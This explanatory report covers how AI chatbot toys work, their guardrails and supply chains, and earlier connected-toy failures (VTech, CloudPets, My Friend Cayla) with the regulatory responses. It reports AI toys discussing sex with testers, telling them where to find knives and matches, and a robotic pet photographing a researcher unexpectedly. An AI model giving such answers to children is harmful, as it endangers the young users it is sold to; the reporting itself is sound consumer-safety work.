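# Security and content failures of AI chatbots built into toys and other consumer devices

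## How a talking AI toy works and who supplies its parts

An AI toy is a doll, stuffed animal or small robot that talks with a child using replies from a language model. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that generates a new reply to whatever a person says to it. The best known are those behind ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI. AI toys belong to an older and wider class called connected toys, which send or receive data over the internet or Bluetooth. Talking connected toys were in shops by 2015, and toys with language models followed about a decade later. One example is BubblePal, a pendant from the Shenzhen company Haivivi that lets children converse with cartoon characters, which dates from July 2024 (Caixin Global, 2026). Makers of smart speakers and cars have since put similar chatbots into their products.

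Outsiders have accessed children's recordings and conversations with these products, and toys have discussed sex with testers or told them where to find knives and matches. Both problems are easier to understand if you know how a toy produces a reply to a child's question.

### From the microphone to the reply

When a child asks a stuffed toy why the moon changes shape, the answer usually comes from a remote server. The toy itself holds a microphone, a speaker, a battery and a small chip with a Wi-Fi connection. The chip supplier Espressif advertises this arrangement in *ESP Large Language Model (LLM) Solution*, offering customers a way to connect a device to a model "without running the LLM directly on the device".

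Toy makers differ over when the microphone records. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the yearly toy survey of the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys and got three to work. Kumma, a teddy bear that the company FoloToy ships from China, records while the child holds down a button in its paw. Miko 3, a wheeled robot with a screen, starts recording when it hears "Hey Miko" or "Hello Miko" and continues for 10 seconds after the child stops speaking. Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio (unrelated to the xAI model of the same name), records everything near it whenever it is on. It interrupted the researchers' conversations with each other several times.

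Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. The supplier Sensory offers versions tuned to children's voices that run on the toy or on a server (*AI That Listens, Sees, and Understands*). Mistakes at this step affect the toy's answer. Miko 3 sometimes registered "Hey Miko, dance" as "CS GO dance" and replied with a description of a move in Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. This also happened when the user's age was set to 5.

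Next, the toy maker's software assembles the text that the model will receive. The system prompt comes first, with standing instructions that cover the child's age, the toy's character and the topics to avoid, for example. Earlier parts of the conversation follow, because a language model retains nothing between requests and the software must resend anything the reply should take into account. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), a study of how young children imagine and test AI toys, describes its own research system, which sends the model the 12 most recent messages and a running summary of what came before. Miko 3 had almost no such memory in its ordinary mode. When a researcher told it that his favorite color was blue and immediately asked what his favorite color was, it replied that it did not know. This makes the toy duller, as Murray and colleagues observe, but it also leaves fewer ways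 for a conversation to drift into unsuitable topics.

The model returns its reply as text. The toy maker may pass this text through a filter, a separate program that blocks or replaces unsuitable passages, before text-to-speech software turns it into speech. *DIY LLM Toys*, a guide to FoloToy's server software, describes a server that converts each sentence to sound as it arrives from the model and sends the sentences to the toy to play in order, which shortens the pause before the toy speaks. A filter in this design would have to check the start of a reply before the model has generated the rest.

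### What stays on the servers

Every company that handles a child's question can keep a copy of it. Most AI toys store their data in the cloud, according to the *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children's media. Toy makers vary widely in what they keep. Curio says it keeps no audio, but it holds transcripts for 90 days. Parents can read them in full in a phone app and delete them sooner. Curio's privacy policy lists four other companies that may collect or hold a child's personal information: OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Azure Cognitive Services and Kids Web Services.

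Miko reserves the right to store biometric data, which can include data from its face recognition feature, for up to three years, and does not name the companies it may share information with. Its app gives parents a summary of use but no transcript. The summary showed 19 minutes for a week in which Murray and colleagues had used the robot for more than an hour. They could find no data policy for Kumma, and the bear began conversations before anyone had asked for a parent's consent. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires that consent before a company collects data from a child under 13.

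As well as parents, a toy maker's staff may be able to read transcripts, through a web console that shows conversations from all the toys the company has sold. A fault in the console can expose every customer, while a fault in one family's app settings exposes only that family. In 2026, the toy maker Bondu turned out to have left children's chat logs open to anyone with a Google account.

### Who controls the guardrails

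A guardrail is any measure that keeps a toy's answers suitable. The first is safety training, done by the model developer, the company that trains the language model and sells access to it. Broadly, people or other programs rate sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful request or soften its reply. The toy maker buys the result and has little say in it. The developers also didn't have small children in mind. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it permits no users under 13 on any of its models, while its policies require companies that build on those models to "keep minors safe".

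The toy maker writes the system prompt, and some toy makers let parents add to it. Curio, for example, offers a "custom prompt" that influences the toy's knowledge and personality. A system prompt costs almost nothing to write or change. But the model receives it as text alongside the rest of the conversation, and an instruction to avoid a topic only makes an answer on that topic less likely.

Filters sit outside the model, so they can stop a reply whatever the model has produced. Either company may supply them. OpenAI gives its customers some tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers are required to use them, or whether they do. Miko lets parents block up to 15 words or phrases. This is about the simplest kind of filter, and a child who describes the same thing in other words will get past it.

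FoloToy let Kumma's owners replace the default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with another through a web page. Changing the model also changes the safety training, even if the toy maker's own instructions stay the same. Common Sense Media blames part of the problem on developers training a model on adult material first and adding child-safety layers afterward, with gaps between them.

### Why nobody can read the answers in advance

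Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, chose its replies from a database of thousands of lines that writers had composed beforehand. A child pressed the doll's belt buckle and spoke, and the doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to a server, where software analyzed the words and picked the most relevant line. The doll could bring up details from a conversation weeks later. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) classes it with the constrained, task-specific AI of its time and contrasts it with toys such as Curio's and Bondu's, whose dialogue is more flexible but shares the inaccuracy and unpredictability of chatbots made for adults.

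Hello Barbie could say only lines from a finite list that employees had approved. This limit was important for safety because someone at Mattel could read the whole script before the doll went on sale. The software could still choose a line that did not fit the question.

A language model builds each reply piece by piece rather than following a script, choosing each piece from many candidates, usually with some randomness. Even with only ten plausible words at each step, a twenty-word reply could take 10^20 forms, and the reply also depends on everything the child has said so far. Murray and colleagues found that the toys they tested did not always give the same answer to the same question. Verghese (2026), in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, a release from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, points out that companies can also change the AI inside a toy remotely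 at any time, including after it is sold.

Toy makers can test only a sample of a toy's possible answers, which gives limited assurance. If a tester asks 300 questions and every answer is suitable, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of unsuitable answers is below about 1%, since (1 − 0.01)^300 is roughly 0.05. Even that conclusion applies only to questions like those tested. If 10,000 children each asked such a toy 30 questions a day, a 1% rate would mean 3,000 unsuitable answers daily. Testing can still catch glaring faults, and more testing catches rarer ones.

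### The companies in the chain

A company that wants to sell an AI toy has to build very little of this itself. Model developers such as OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral rent out access to their models. Other firms sell the remaining parts ready-made. Espressif offers software for the device, the cloud and the app along with its chips. Tuya Smart, which showed its AI toy package at the 2026 Spielwarenmesse toy fair, has a platform that lets customers set a toy's personality and memory without training a model. Tuya also advertises that smart devices built on its platform are ready for mass production in 15 days on average. The company's figure covers more than toys, but a schedule close to it would leave little time to test a toy's conversations.

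The toy maker combines the parts and sells the product under its brand. Murray and colleagues report more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone. Chenghai in Guangdong, one of the centers of the trade, makes nearly half of China's plastic toys, according to Caixin Global. The largest Western toy makers have been slower to enter the market. Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025 but, after protests from child safety advocates, said it would delay its plans (The National, 2025).

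Buyers learn little about any of this. Curio's website describes its model as built by Curio specifically for its toys, and a parent has to read the privacy policy to find any mention of OpenAI and Perplexity AI. "Right now, we have practically no idea how AI toys are being tested", R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's investigations, said in a statement Fairplay published.

Marketplaces are the last link in the supply chain. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. It lists Kumma at $99 and a stuffed panda from GoLabs at $120. Some toys also need a subscription, such as a plastic bunny from the toy maker Alilo, whose chatbot costs $4.99 a month. Little-known third-party vendors sold most of the toys on Amazon. Amazon has since removed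 a number of the toys and now requires brands to get approval in advance, as Giella reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026).

Companies advertise these toys for young children. Alilo markets its bunny for children as young as 3, Curio offered its rocket for ages 3 to 12, and Miko listed its Miko 3 for ages 5 to 10. Many Amazon listings had "for kids 3+" in the title even though the seller had set the age field to 16 to 18.

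The best figures on market size come from China. Its industry ministry valued the country's AI toy market at about 24.6 billion yuan (US$3.59 billion) in 2024 and projected around 29 billion for 2025, according to Newsgd. The ministry's definition is probably broad. It put all domestic toy retail sales in 2024 at 97.85 billion yuan, according to Shenzhen Government Online, and toys with language models are unlikely to have made up a quarter of that already. The retailer JD.com put the AI toy market at just over 10 billion yuan in 2023 and forecast more than 100 billion by 2030, according to Beijing Review (2026). JD.com gives the growth rate as over 50% a year, but a tenfold rise in seven years is about 39% a year.

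### Security failures and content failures

In a security failure, an unauthorized person gets access to a device or its data. In a content failure, the product gives an answer unsuitable for the children it is sold for. Security failures come from radio links, passwords, servers and consoles, while content failures come from the model and its guardrails, so fixing one kind does not fix the other.

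A toy can have a security failure without using a language model. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2017), Germany banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll of the Hello Barbie era, as a spying device. Alilo's bunny and GoLabs' panda gave PIRG's testers sexually explicit answers in 2026, but Daily Voice did not report a data leak from either toy in its coverage of the tests.

Many products have both security and content problems. Kumma became known for its answers, but its set-up also ran over an unsecured Wi-Fi hotspot. Bondu became known for its exposed chat logs, but it was also one of three toys in a Common Sense Media test in which reviewers rated 27% of the answers as inappropriate for children. The reviewers chose some of the questions to probe sensitive topics, so that percentage does not measure ordinary play. In the same organization's poll, only 4% of parents whose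 children use AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, though 33% were unsure whether there had been one.

The terms "security failure" and "content failure" don't cover data that the toy maker itself gathers beyond what a parent expects. In PIRG's 2026 tests, a robotic pet from the company Ropet unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, including in a mode that Ropet claims prevents new photos. No outsider had broken in, and the pet had not said anything wrong.

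## VTech and CloudPets: stolen records and recordings, 2015 to 2018

In November 2015 a hacker copied the records of millions of families from VTech, a Hong Kong company that makes electronic learning toys. A little over a year later, strangers copied the customer database of CloudPets, a range of stuffed animals that carried voice messages between parents and children. Neither company's toys used a language model, but both companies kept children's messages on servers, as many makers of AI toys do now, and the data was taken from those servers.

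### The VTech breach

Parents had to register on Learning Lodge, VTech's download site, to get games and e-books for a VTech tablet or toy laptop. The form had fields for the parent's name, home address and email address, a password, the answer to a secret question, and the child's name, gender and date of birth. Kid Connect, an app available through Learning Lodge, let a child exchange text messages, voice messages and photos with a parent's phone.

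The hacker got in through SQL injection, a well-known attack that enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text. He then moved through the company's network, helped by working passwords that VTech had stored in a test system, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Connected toy manufacturer improves safeguards to adequately protect children’s information* (2018). VTech had no monitoring that would have shown customer data leaving its network, and it learned of the breach from a journalist.

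The journalist worked for Motherboard, a technology news site. The hacker had sent the site files of customer data and said he planned to do "nothing" with them. The journalist asked Troy Hunt, a security researcher who runs a service that tells people when their email address appears in a breach, to check whether the files were genuine. In *When children are breached*, Hunt describes writing to 18 of the service's subscribers whose details appeared in the files and asking them to confirm facts such as their month of birth and their city. Six answered within a day, and all of them confirmed that the details were correct.

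The largest file held 4,833,678 different email addresses, along with names, home addresses and passwords. VTech had scrambled the passwords with MD5, a method so weak that an attacker could recover most of them quickly, and stored the secret questions and answers in plain text. Other files listed the first names, birth dates and genders of 227,622 children, who were five years old on average when their accounts were created. Anyone with the files could link the children to their parents, and so to a home address.

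A few days later, the hacker told Motherboard that he had also downloaded over 190 gigabytes of photos of parents and children, and he supplied 3,832 image files as a sample. He had also found about a year of chat messages between parents and children, and several audio files. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2018), explained in a post for businesses that VTech had encrypted the photos and audio, but a database the hacker reached also contained the keys to decrypt them.

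Motherboard's first report gave a figure of more than 200,000 children because it counted only those in the files. VTech (2018) gives far higher totals: 4,863,209 parent accounts and 6,368,509 child profiles on Learning Lodge, plus 235,708 parent accounts and 227,705 child profiles on its gaming websites. About 1.2 million of the Learning Lodge profiles had Kid Connect enabled. An FAQ published soon after the breach (VTech, 2015) listed 9,000 fewer parent accounts. The whole difference is in the US figure, which was 2,212,863 in the FAQ and 2,221,863 in VTech (2018). The later figure is probably right, since the file Hunt examined had 4,862,625 rows, more than the FAQ's total.

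These totals cover everything on the servers the hacker entered. VTech could not work out exactly what he had copied, so it assumed he had copied all of it.

### What VTech said and did

Motherboard's reporter emailed VTech on November 23. VTech says it found irregular activity the next day, confirmed the breach on November 26, and published a statement and emailed customers on November 27. Motherboard noted that the statement omitted the number of records and the exposure of children's identities. VTech took Learning Lodge, Kid Connect and 13 websites offline on November 29, which is also the date it gives for the end of the unauthorized access. The hacker could therefore still get in for two days after the announcement.

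VTech stressed from the start that its databases held no credit card information. However, the Canadian commissioner's list of the data they held includes the last four digits and expiration dates of customers' cards. These details are not enough to make a purchase, but customers would not have known from VTech's statements that the company stored them.

Hunt found that a criminal could have obtained VTech's customer data without breaking in. The company's websites sent passwords and children's details over unencrypted connections. Hunt's *No, VTech cannot simply absolve itself of security responsibility* later described how they also returned family records without checking who was asking. He opened two accounts and could read the data of one while logged in to the other. VTech had called the incident an "orchestrated and sophisticated attack", which is hard to reconcile with these flaws.

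VTech changed its terms and conditions on Christmas Eve 2015, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VTech Tells Customers to ‘Assume Responsibility’ Following Breach*. Customers now had to agree that anything they sent "may be intercepted or later acquired by unauthorized parties", and that VTech would never owe them more than they had paid for the device. A spokeswoman defended the terms in a report on the website of RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, saying that no online company can promise it won't be hacked and that such clauses are commonplace. The first claim is true, but the digital rights group EFF pointed out that the terms might be unenforceable in the US and Europe, where the law already required companies to protect this kind of data.

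British police arrested a man over the breach in December 2015. In November 2016, at age 22, he received a formal caution for unauthorized access to computer material. Investigators recovered the data from his devices, and VTech told the Canadian commissioner it had no sign that he had passed copies to anyone besides the reporter, who shared some of the data with Hunt. However, the hacker had warned Motherboard that someone else could have taken the same data before him.

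### COPPA and the 2018 settlement

COPPA, the US children's privacy law, applies to commercial websites and online services directed to children under 13, and to any others whose operators know they are collecting information from such a child. It gives operators three main duties, which the FTC (2018) set out when it announced its case against VTech. They must tell parents what they collect and how they will use it, in a posted privacy policy and in a notice sent directly to parents. They must get a parent's consent before collecting a child's information, and make a reasonable effort to check that the consent comes from a parent. They must also take reasonable measures to keep the information confidential and secure.

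The court order attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for Entry of the Stipulated Order* (2018) defines "personal information" to include names, addresses, device serial numbers, and any photo, video or audio file that contains a child's image or voice. A toy that stores recordings of a young child on a server will therefore usually come under the law, even if the child never gives a name.

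The VTech case was the FTC's first COPPA case involving connected toys. The Justice Department filed the complaint on the agency's behalf on January 8, 2018, along with a settlement VTech had already accepted. The FTC alleged that VTech had failed in all three duties. According to the complaint, the company had not linked to its privacy policy everywhere Kid Connect collected data, had not sent parents direct notice, and had no adequate way to tell whether the person opening an account was a parent or a child.

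On security, the FTC alleged that the company:

- had no comprehensive information security program
- did not properly separate its live website from its test environment
- had no system to detect intruders
- did not watch for attempts to move personal information off its network
- did not test its defenses against well-known attacks such as SQL injection
- gave employees no reasonable security guidance or training.

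COPPA protects information that companies collect from children, so these charges centered on Kid Connect, which had about 638,000 children's accounts. Parents had entered most of the Learning Lodge records, so for those the FTC relied on the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive statements. VTech's privacy policy had said that it would encrypt most registration data in transit, but the FTC alleged that it had encrypted none.

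VTech paid $650,000 under an order that also permanently bars it from violating COPPA or misdescribing its security. The order requires a full security program, with an independent audit every two years for 20 years. VTech neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It described them as "technical violations" and past weaknesses, and said it had designed Kid Connect so that parents knew what it collected.

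The fine was about a dollar for each child's Kid Connect account. Motherboard put VTech's annual revenue at almost $2 billion, so the company would bring in the amount of the fine in roughly three hours. The audits are the more demanding part of the settlement, because VTech has to pay for security and keep proving that it works until the late 2030s.

VTech made much of the repair before the settlement. The Canadian commissioner, who investigated alongside the FTC and reported on the same day, found that VTech had broken Canada's privacy law but had since fixed the problems. The company had started regular testing, cut back administrator accounts, encrypted data in transit and begun to monitor what left its network. The commissioner attributed some of these changes to the breach and others to pressure from regulators, but did not say which. The office was more confident that the changes would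 last because VTech faced 20 years of audits.

### CloudPets and the open database

CloudPets were stuffed animals from Spiral Toys, a small California company. A parent or grandparent recorded a message in a phone app, and the toy received it over Bluetooth and played it. The child could record a reply on the toy.

In February 2017 someone in circles that trade stolen data sent Hunt about 583,000 CloudPets account records. A student in a security workshop Hunt was teaching had bought the toy for his daughter. The file contained the student's record, dated Christmas Day, and his old password matched it. *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed* traces the records to a database that the company had left on the public internet without a password. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had already indexed the database.

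Screenshots that a second person had sent to Motherboard showed a total of 821,296 accounts and 2,182,337 voice messages. CNN (2017) and many others reported rounded versions of these figures. The database held the web address of each audio file on Amazon's storage service, not the recordings themselves, but anyone with the address could play the file without logging in. Hunt listened only to clips whose owners had agreed, including one of a small girl telling her parents that she loved them. Nobody has established how many of the other recordings strangers downloaded, so Mic's *Target and Walmart stop selling the superhackable kids’ toy CloudPets* (2018) overstates the evidence when it describes a breach that leaked 2 million recordings.

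Attackers could also have got in by cracking customers' passwords. CloudPets had hashed them with bcrypt, a much stronger method than VTech's, but it allowed passwords of a single letter, and its own tutorial used one with three letters. Hunt tried a handful of common passwords and quickly recovered a large number, each of which would have opened a family's account and its messages.

### Unanswered warnings and ransom notes

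People had tried to tell the company. Hunt counts four attempts over six days:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 25, 2016 | Earliest date for which Shodan's history shows the open databases |
| December 30 | One person emails CloudPets about the problem |
| December 31 | Hunt's source writes to the support address, then to the contact listed for the web domain |
| January 4, 2017 | The same source writes to the company that hosts the server |
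| January 7 | The original databases are gone, and one named "PLEASE_READ" has appeared |
| January 8 | Two more databases with similar names appear |
| January 13 | Shodan finds no open database on the server |

Shodan stores the names of databases but not their contents, so the ransom demands are inferred, though the evidence for them is strong. Criminals were wiping unprotected databases across the internet that month, and on other servers a database called "PLEASE_READ" contained a demand for one bitcoin.

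Spiral Toys' chief executive first denied that the company had received any warnings and called the matter "a very minimal issue". He then acknowledged that a reporter had tried to reach the company several times, but said "you don't respond to some random person about a data breach". In a notice to California's attorney general, the company said it was first warned on February 22 but also that it had fixed the breach on January 9, which means it had known of a problem for more than six weeks before customers heard of it. The company promised in the notice to email around 500,000 users, about 320,000 fewer than the number of accounts in the database.

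### The shops drop CloudPets

The toy itself was also insecure. It used none of Bluetooth's built-in security features, so a stranger within radio range could connect to it. Paul Stone of the firm Context Security, who found the flaw, had been trying to reach Spiral Toys since October 2016. In the same month that the CloudPets story broke, Germany banned the doll My Friend Cayla over a similar worry about strangers and microphones.

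Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the security firm Cure53 test CloudPets again in March 2018. The toy still had the Bluetooth fault, according to CBS News' *Amazon will stop selling connected toy filled with security issues*. It also accepted altered software without checking where it came from, and the app sent users to a web address that was for sale, so a scammer could have bought it and set up a page there. Walmart and Target stopped selling the toy around the start of June. Amazon followed on June 5, a day after Mozilla contacted it and more than 15 months after Hunt's findings became public.

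Mozilla cites this as proof that pressure on shops works. Its February 2019 statement, *Retailers*, argues that shops do not want their names attached to insecure goods, and that a company will have to improve a product once shops drop it. CloudPets is a weak example of the second point. According to Threatpost, Spiral Toys had gone out of business in 2017, so there was no longer a company to improve the toys. The shops removed only about 20 items in total, and Amazon removed only one, a unicorn. The bears already in children's bedrooms still accepted connections from strangers.

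### Two failures on the server

The server faults exposed every customer at once to anyone in the world, while the Bluetooth fault exposed one toy at a time to someone nearby. Families could do little about the server faults. A strong password would have helped a CloudPets owner somewhat, but it would not have hidden a child's name or birthday. The surest protection was for the company to store less data. One British father asked Motherboard why VTech needed his address "just so I can download a couple of free books for my kid".

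Both companies were also careless with test systems, which developers use to try out changes and often guard less closely than the live service. The hacker reached real customers' data through VTech's test environment. CloudPets stored real customers' data in databases labeled "test" and "staging", where using made-up records would have made a breach much less harmful.

The FTC could fine VTech and impose a 20-year order because the company had money and a US subsidiary. Spiral Toys had a market value of about $262,000 when Hunt wrote, so a fine would have been hard to collect. Naked Security reported that Senator Mark Warner asked the FTC in March 2017 to investigate CloudPets and similar toys, but coverage of the toy's removal from sale the following year mentions no penalty. A small toy maker may go out of business after a failure this serious, leaving its customers with the toys and no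 way to find out who has their recordings.

Neither case did much to improve the rest of the market. The VTech order binds only VTech. In early 2019, Mozilla checked 18 connected products of various kinds, and nine failed to meet its five basic requirements, which included encryption, strong passwords and a contact for people reporting faults. A later audit of 10 popular connected toys for the Mozilla Foundation found significant vulnerabilities. In 2026, campaigners were pressing Amazon again, this time over AI toys. Bondu's chat logs were exposed the same year and, like the CloudPets database, could be read without breaking in.

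## My Friend Cayla: the doll Germany banned in 2017

On February 17, 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a Bluetooth fault much like the one in CloudPets. The regulator treated the doll itself as an illegal listening device, so the ban did not depend on anyone having stolen data. The core of the law it applied dates from 1986 and was a response to Cold War fears of miniature bugs.

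### What Cayla could do

Cayla contained a Bluetooth microphone and speaker that connected to an app on a phone or tablet. The app sent the child's speech to a server that turned it into text. The doll answered some questions, such as one about a favorite color, with a prepared line. When a child asked who Barack Obama was, the app looked up the name on Wikipedia and the doll read out part of the article word for word.

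Genesis Toys made Cayla and the i-Que Intelligent Robot, which worked the same way but told more jokes and science facts. Both toys were for ages 4 and up. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016) gives their prices in Norway as about $70 and $120. ToyQuest provided the app, Nuance Communications provided the speech recognition, and Vivid distributed the toys in Britain, Germany and several other European countries.

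### What the Norwegian tests found

The council examined Cayla, i-Que and Mattel's Hello Barbie in 2016. It read each toy's terms of use and hired the consultancy Bouvet to test the toys.

Cayla and i-Que accepted a Bluetooth connection from any phone nearby, without requiring a code or a button press on the toy. A stranger who connected could listen to the room and talk to the child. In tests for Bouvet's *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016), ordinary phones could make a first connection from up to 13 meters away in the open and about a meter away through a double-glazed window, but not through a concrete wall. A phone that had connected before could reconnect from farther away, even through the wall. The council's own summary gives a radius of 15 meters, or somewhat less through concrete, which suggests a greater risk from passers-by than these results do.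 Someone who had once been in the house was a more realistic risk. Bouvet did not test stronger radio equipment.

According to Bouvet, the toys' makers could easily have fixed the fault by requiring a button press on the toy or a random passkey. Bouvet thought the makers had most likely weighed security against cost and ease of use.

The companies had known about the problem for almost two years, since the security group Pen Test Partners demonstrated it in early 2015. Vivid then told the BBC that this was "an isolated example carried out by a specialist team", and a Genesis representative told the Wall Street Journal that the company had fixed the vulnerabilities. The Norwegian tests contradict both statements. In 2016 Genesis released a new version of the doll, Party Time Cayla, with the same open connection.

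While a child was talking, the app also uploaded data to an address in Burlington, Massachusetts, where Nuance has its main offices. Bouvet inferred from the size of the uploads that they were voice recordings. The app encrypted them, but without access to the servers, Bouvet could not check how Nuance stored the recordings or who could hear them.

Nuance also sold systems that identify people by their voices, and it advertised them to military, intelligence and police customers. Bouvet's tests give no evidence that Nuance used children's recordings for this. But Nuance's privacy policy let it use customers' data for marketing and share the data with companies it did not name. Under the same policy, people under 18 were not supposed to send Nuance any information about themselves, but a child could hardly avoid doing so while talking to the doll. OpenAI's minimum age of 13 creates a similar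 mismatch in AI toys that use its models.

The terms of use for Cayla and i-Que were 6,250 words long. ToyQuest reserved the right to collect the names in a phone's address book to improve its "other services and products", though Bouvet did not see the app do this. Genesis reserved the right to show advertising based on personal information, but the testers saw no sign that Genesis itself received any data. Parents had to keep checking a website to learn of changes to the terms. One link to Cayla's privacy policy led back to the doll's home page.

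Some of Cayla's prepared lines praised Disney films such as *The Little Mermaid*, and ToyQuest had licensing agreements with Disney. NPR (2017) reported that consumer groups saw this as stealth marketing to children. The council wrote more cautiously that it "can be a case of marketing within the toy", and did not establish that Disney had paid for the lines.

Both toys also had a word filter. In the Norwegian version, the filter blocked the words for "homosexual", "bisexual" and "atheism", but not those for "heterosexual" or "Christianity".

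Hello Barbie did better on security because its microphone worked only while the child pressed a button. The council filed no complaint about it, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM.

### A law against disguised microphones

The European Union had a directive on toy safety, but it dealt with physical dangers such as fire, chemicals and electric shock. The council suggested that this left a gap in the law. Germany could act quickly because it already had a general ban on disguised bugs, in section 90 of its Telecommunications Act. A device broke this law if it:

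- could transmit without a wire
- looked like some other object, or was hidden inside an everyday one
- was particularly suitable for listening to private speech, or taking pictures, without the other person noticing
- was intended for that purpose.

The law prohibited making, importing, selling and even owning such a device, with a penalty of up to two years in prison or a fine. *Mit Schirm, Charme und Kamera*, a legal paper by Möllers, Vogelgesang and colleagues from Saarland University, written around the start of 2017, traces the rule to a 1984 bill that warned of "mini-spies". Parliament extended the rule to cameras in 2004.

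The word "intended" made it harder to apply the law to a toy. Parliament had added it in 2012 to limit the ban to devices that obviously served only for secret listening or filming. On that reading, a doll that answers children's questions would be legal. Möllers and colleagues argued for an objective test, under which a device with a hidden listening function counts as intended for secret listening, whatever its manufacturer had in mind. Otherwise, they pointed out, the maker of a pen with a hidden camera could avoid the ban by calling it a pocket document scanner.

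### The ban

Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2017) explained that the country bans any toy that can transmit signals and can record sound or images without detection. It described three dangers. Someone could record and transmit what the child or other people said without the parents' knowledge. A company could use the toy to advertise directly to the child or the parents. And if the manufacturer had not protected the wireless connection, anyone nearby could listen in.

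The unprotected Bluetooth link was only part of the agency's case. Adding a passcode might not have made the doll legal, because the company could still have received recordings from a microphone that visitors did not know about.

The agency's reasoning has two weak points. Its English summary of section 90 includes the requirement that a device be "particularly suitable" for secret listening but omits the requirement that it be intended for this, which was harder to prove. The agency also doesn't mention that Cayla's necklace lit up while the microphone was on. A manufacturer could have argued that the light made the recording detectable. However, a child or visitor would not necessarily have known what the light meant, and nothing on the doll showed that a phone was connected.

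The agency had already worked with distributors to take dolls off the market. It banned shops from selling Cayla and announced that it would inspect other interactive toys, according to *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll* (Conradis, 2017).

Parents who had bought the doll now owned an illegal device. Three days after the ban, Thuringia's data protection commissioner (TLfDI) wrote in *Small sister is watching you!* (2017) that Cayla was in thousands of children's bedrooms. The federal agency had not asked sellers for customers' names and did not plan to take action against parents. It assumed parents would make sure the doll posed no risk, but left any criminal charges to prosecutors.

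Reuters' *Germany bans talking doll Cayla, citing security risk* (2017) reports that the agency recommended destroying the doll. The agency's English statement does not include this recommendation, but it would be consistent with the agency's earlier practice. When the agency acted against more than 70 sellers of hidden cameras in 2016, both sellers and buyers had to destroy the devices.

The toy trade played down the danger. The UK Toy Retailers Association said Cayla "offers no special risk" and saw "no reason for alarm", according to the BBC's *German parents told to destroy Cayla dolls over hacking fears*. Vivid had earlier claimed that only specialists had hacked the doll, in isolated cases, but Bouvet's testers had needed only ordinary phones.

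### Complaints in Norway, the US and France

The Norwegian Consumer Council took its findings to several authorities in Norway. It sent its *Complaint regarding user agreements and privacy policies for internet-connected toys*, dated December 6, 2016, to the data protection authority and the consumer ombudsman. After the German ban, the European consumer organization BEUC published *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla*, which urged other EU countries to follow. Some Dutch shops refunded customers even though the manufacturers had not recalled the doll, according to Consumers International's *Connected toys*.

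US consumer groups filed a complaint against Genesis and Nuance with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on December 6, 2016. They alleged that the toys collected children's personal information in violation of COPPA, according to Fairplay's *Internet-Connected Toys Are Spying on Kids, Threatening Their Privacy and Security* (2016). The FTC promised to "carefully review" the complaint, according to EPIC (2017), the privacy group that led it. The agency confirmed its review on January 10, 2017, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

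By then Walmart and Toys "R" Us had stopped selling the toys, and Senator Edward Markey had started an inquiry into the data practices of Genesis Toys and Nuance. In December 2017 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups were still asking the FTC to act. The following month the agency brought a case against VTech, a different toy maker.

France used its data protection law. According to Privacy International's *French DPA demands security fixes to connected toys*, the French data regulator, CNIL, inspected the toys online in January and November 2017 and sent a questionnaire to Genesis's headquarters in Hong Kong. CNIL confirmed that anyone nearby with a Bluetooth device could connect to the toys unnoticed. Its *Pour les intégrateurs d'assistants vocaux*, a later guide for companies that build voice assistants into products, describes the two breaches CNIL found: the company had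 failed to respect people's privacy and had not told them how it used their data.

CNIL also found that the company collected children's voices and the content of their conversations. Bouvet saw no recordings going to Genesis, but both findings can be true because a company can be legally responsible for data that its supplier receives.

CNIL issued a formal notice rather than a fine or a sales ban. The decision, dated November 20, 2017 and published two weeks later, gave Genesis two months to comply, according to the law firm CMS. CNIL closed the case on July 20, 2018, according to its *Bilan d'activité 2018*. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that CNIL had found that Genesis had dealt with "several of the issues" and that the toys no longer processed data covered by the French act. These findings do not establish that anyone fixed the Bluetooth link in dolls families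 already owned.

Germany acted about ten weeks after the Norwegian findings came out, while the French notice took almost a year. But CNIL could examine what data the company collected and what it told parents, which section 90 did not cover.

### The German law today

In 2021, Germany moved the rule into a new privacy act, which the government had told the Bundestag would end legal uncertainty caused by overlapping laws. The rule is now section 8 of that act, known as the TDDDG. According to the English translation in DATUREX's *Misuse of Telecommunications Installations*, current as of January 2026, it still prohibits making, importing, selling or owning a disguised listening device. It also largely settles the dispute over "intended" by treating a device as intended for secret listening if the person affected cannot clearly recognize the recording function during normal use. This is close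 to the test that Möllers and colleagues had proposed, and it would have made the case against Cayla easier.

The law still applies only to disguised devices. As Möllers and colleagues explained, the old version did not cover an undisguised bug, a baby monitor or a recorder that only stored sound locally. Neither version regulates what a toy tells a child or how a company protects its servers. Leaving a database open to the internet, as happened with the CloudPets records, would not break this law, and neither would having a toy praise a Disney film, although the agency had mentioned advertising as a danger.

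An AI toy with a hidden microphone could come under section 8. Curio's always-listening Grok would be harder to defend than FoloToy's push-to-talk Kumma. Kumma's unsuitable answers would not affect whether section 8 applied to it.

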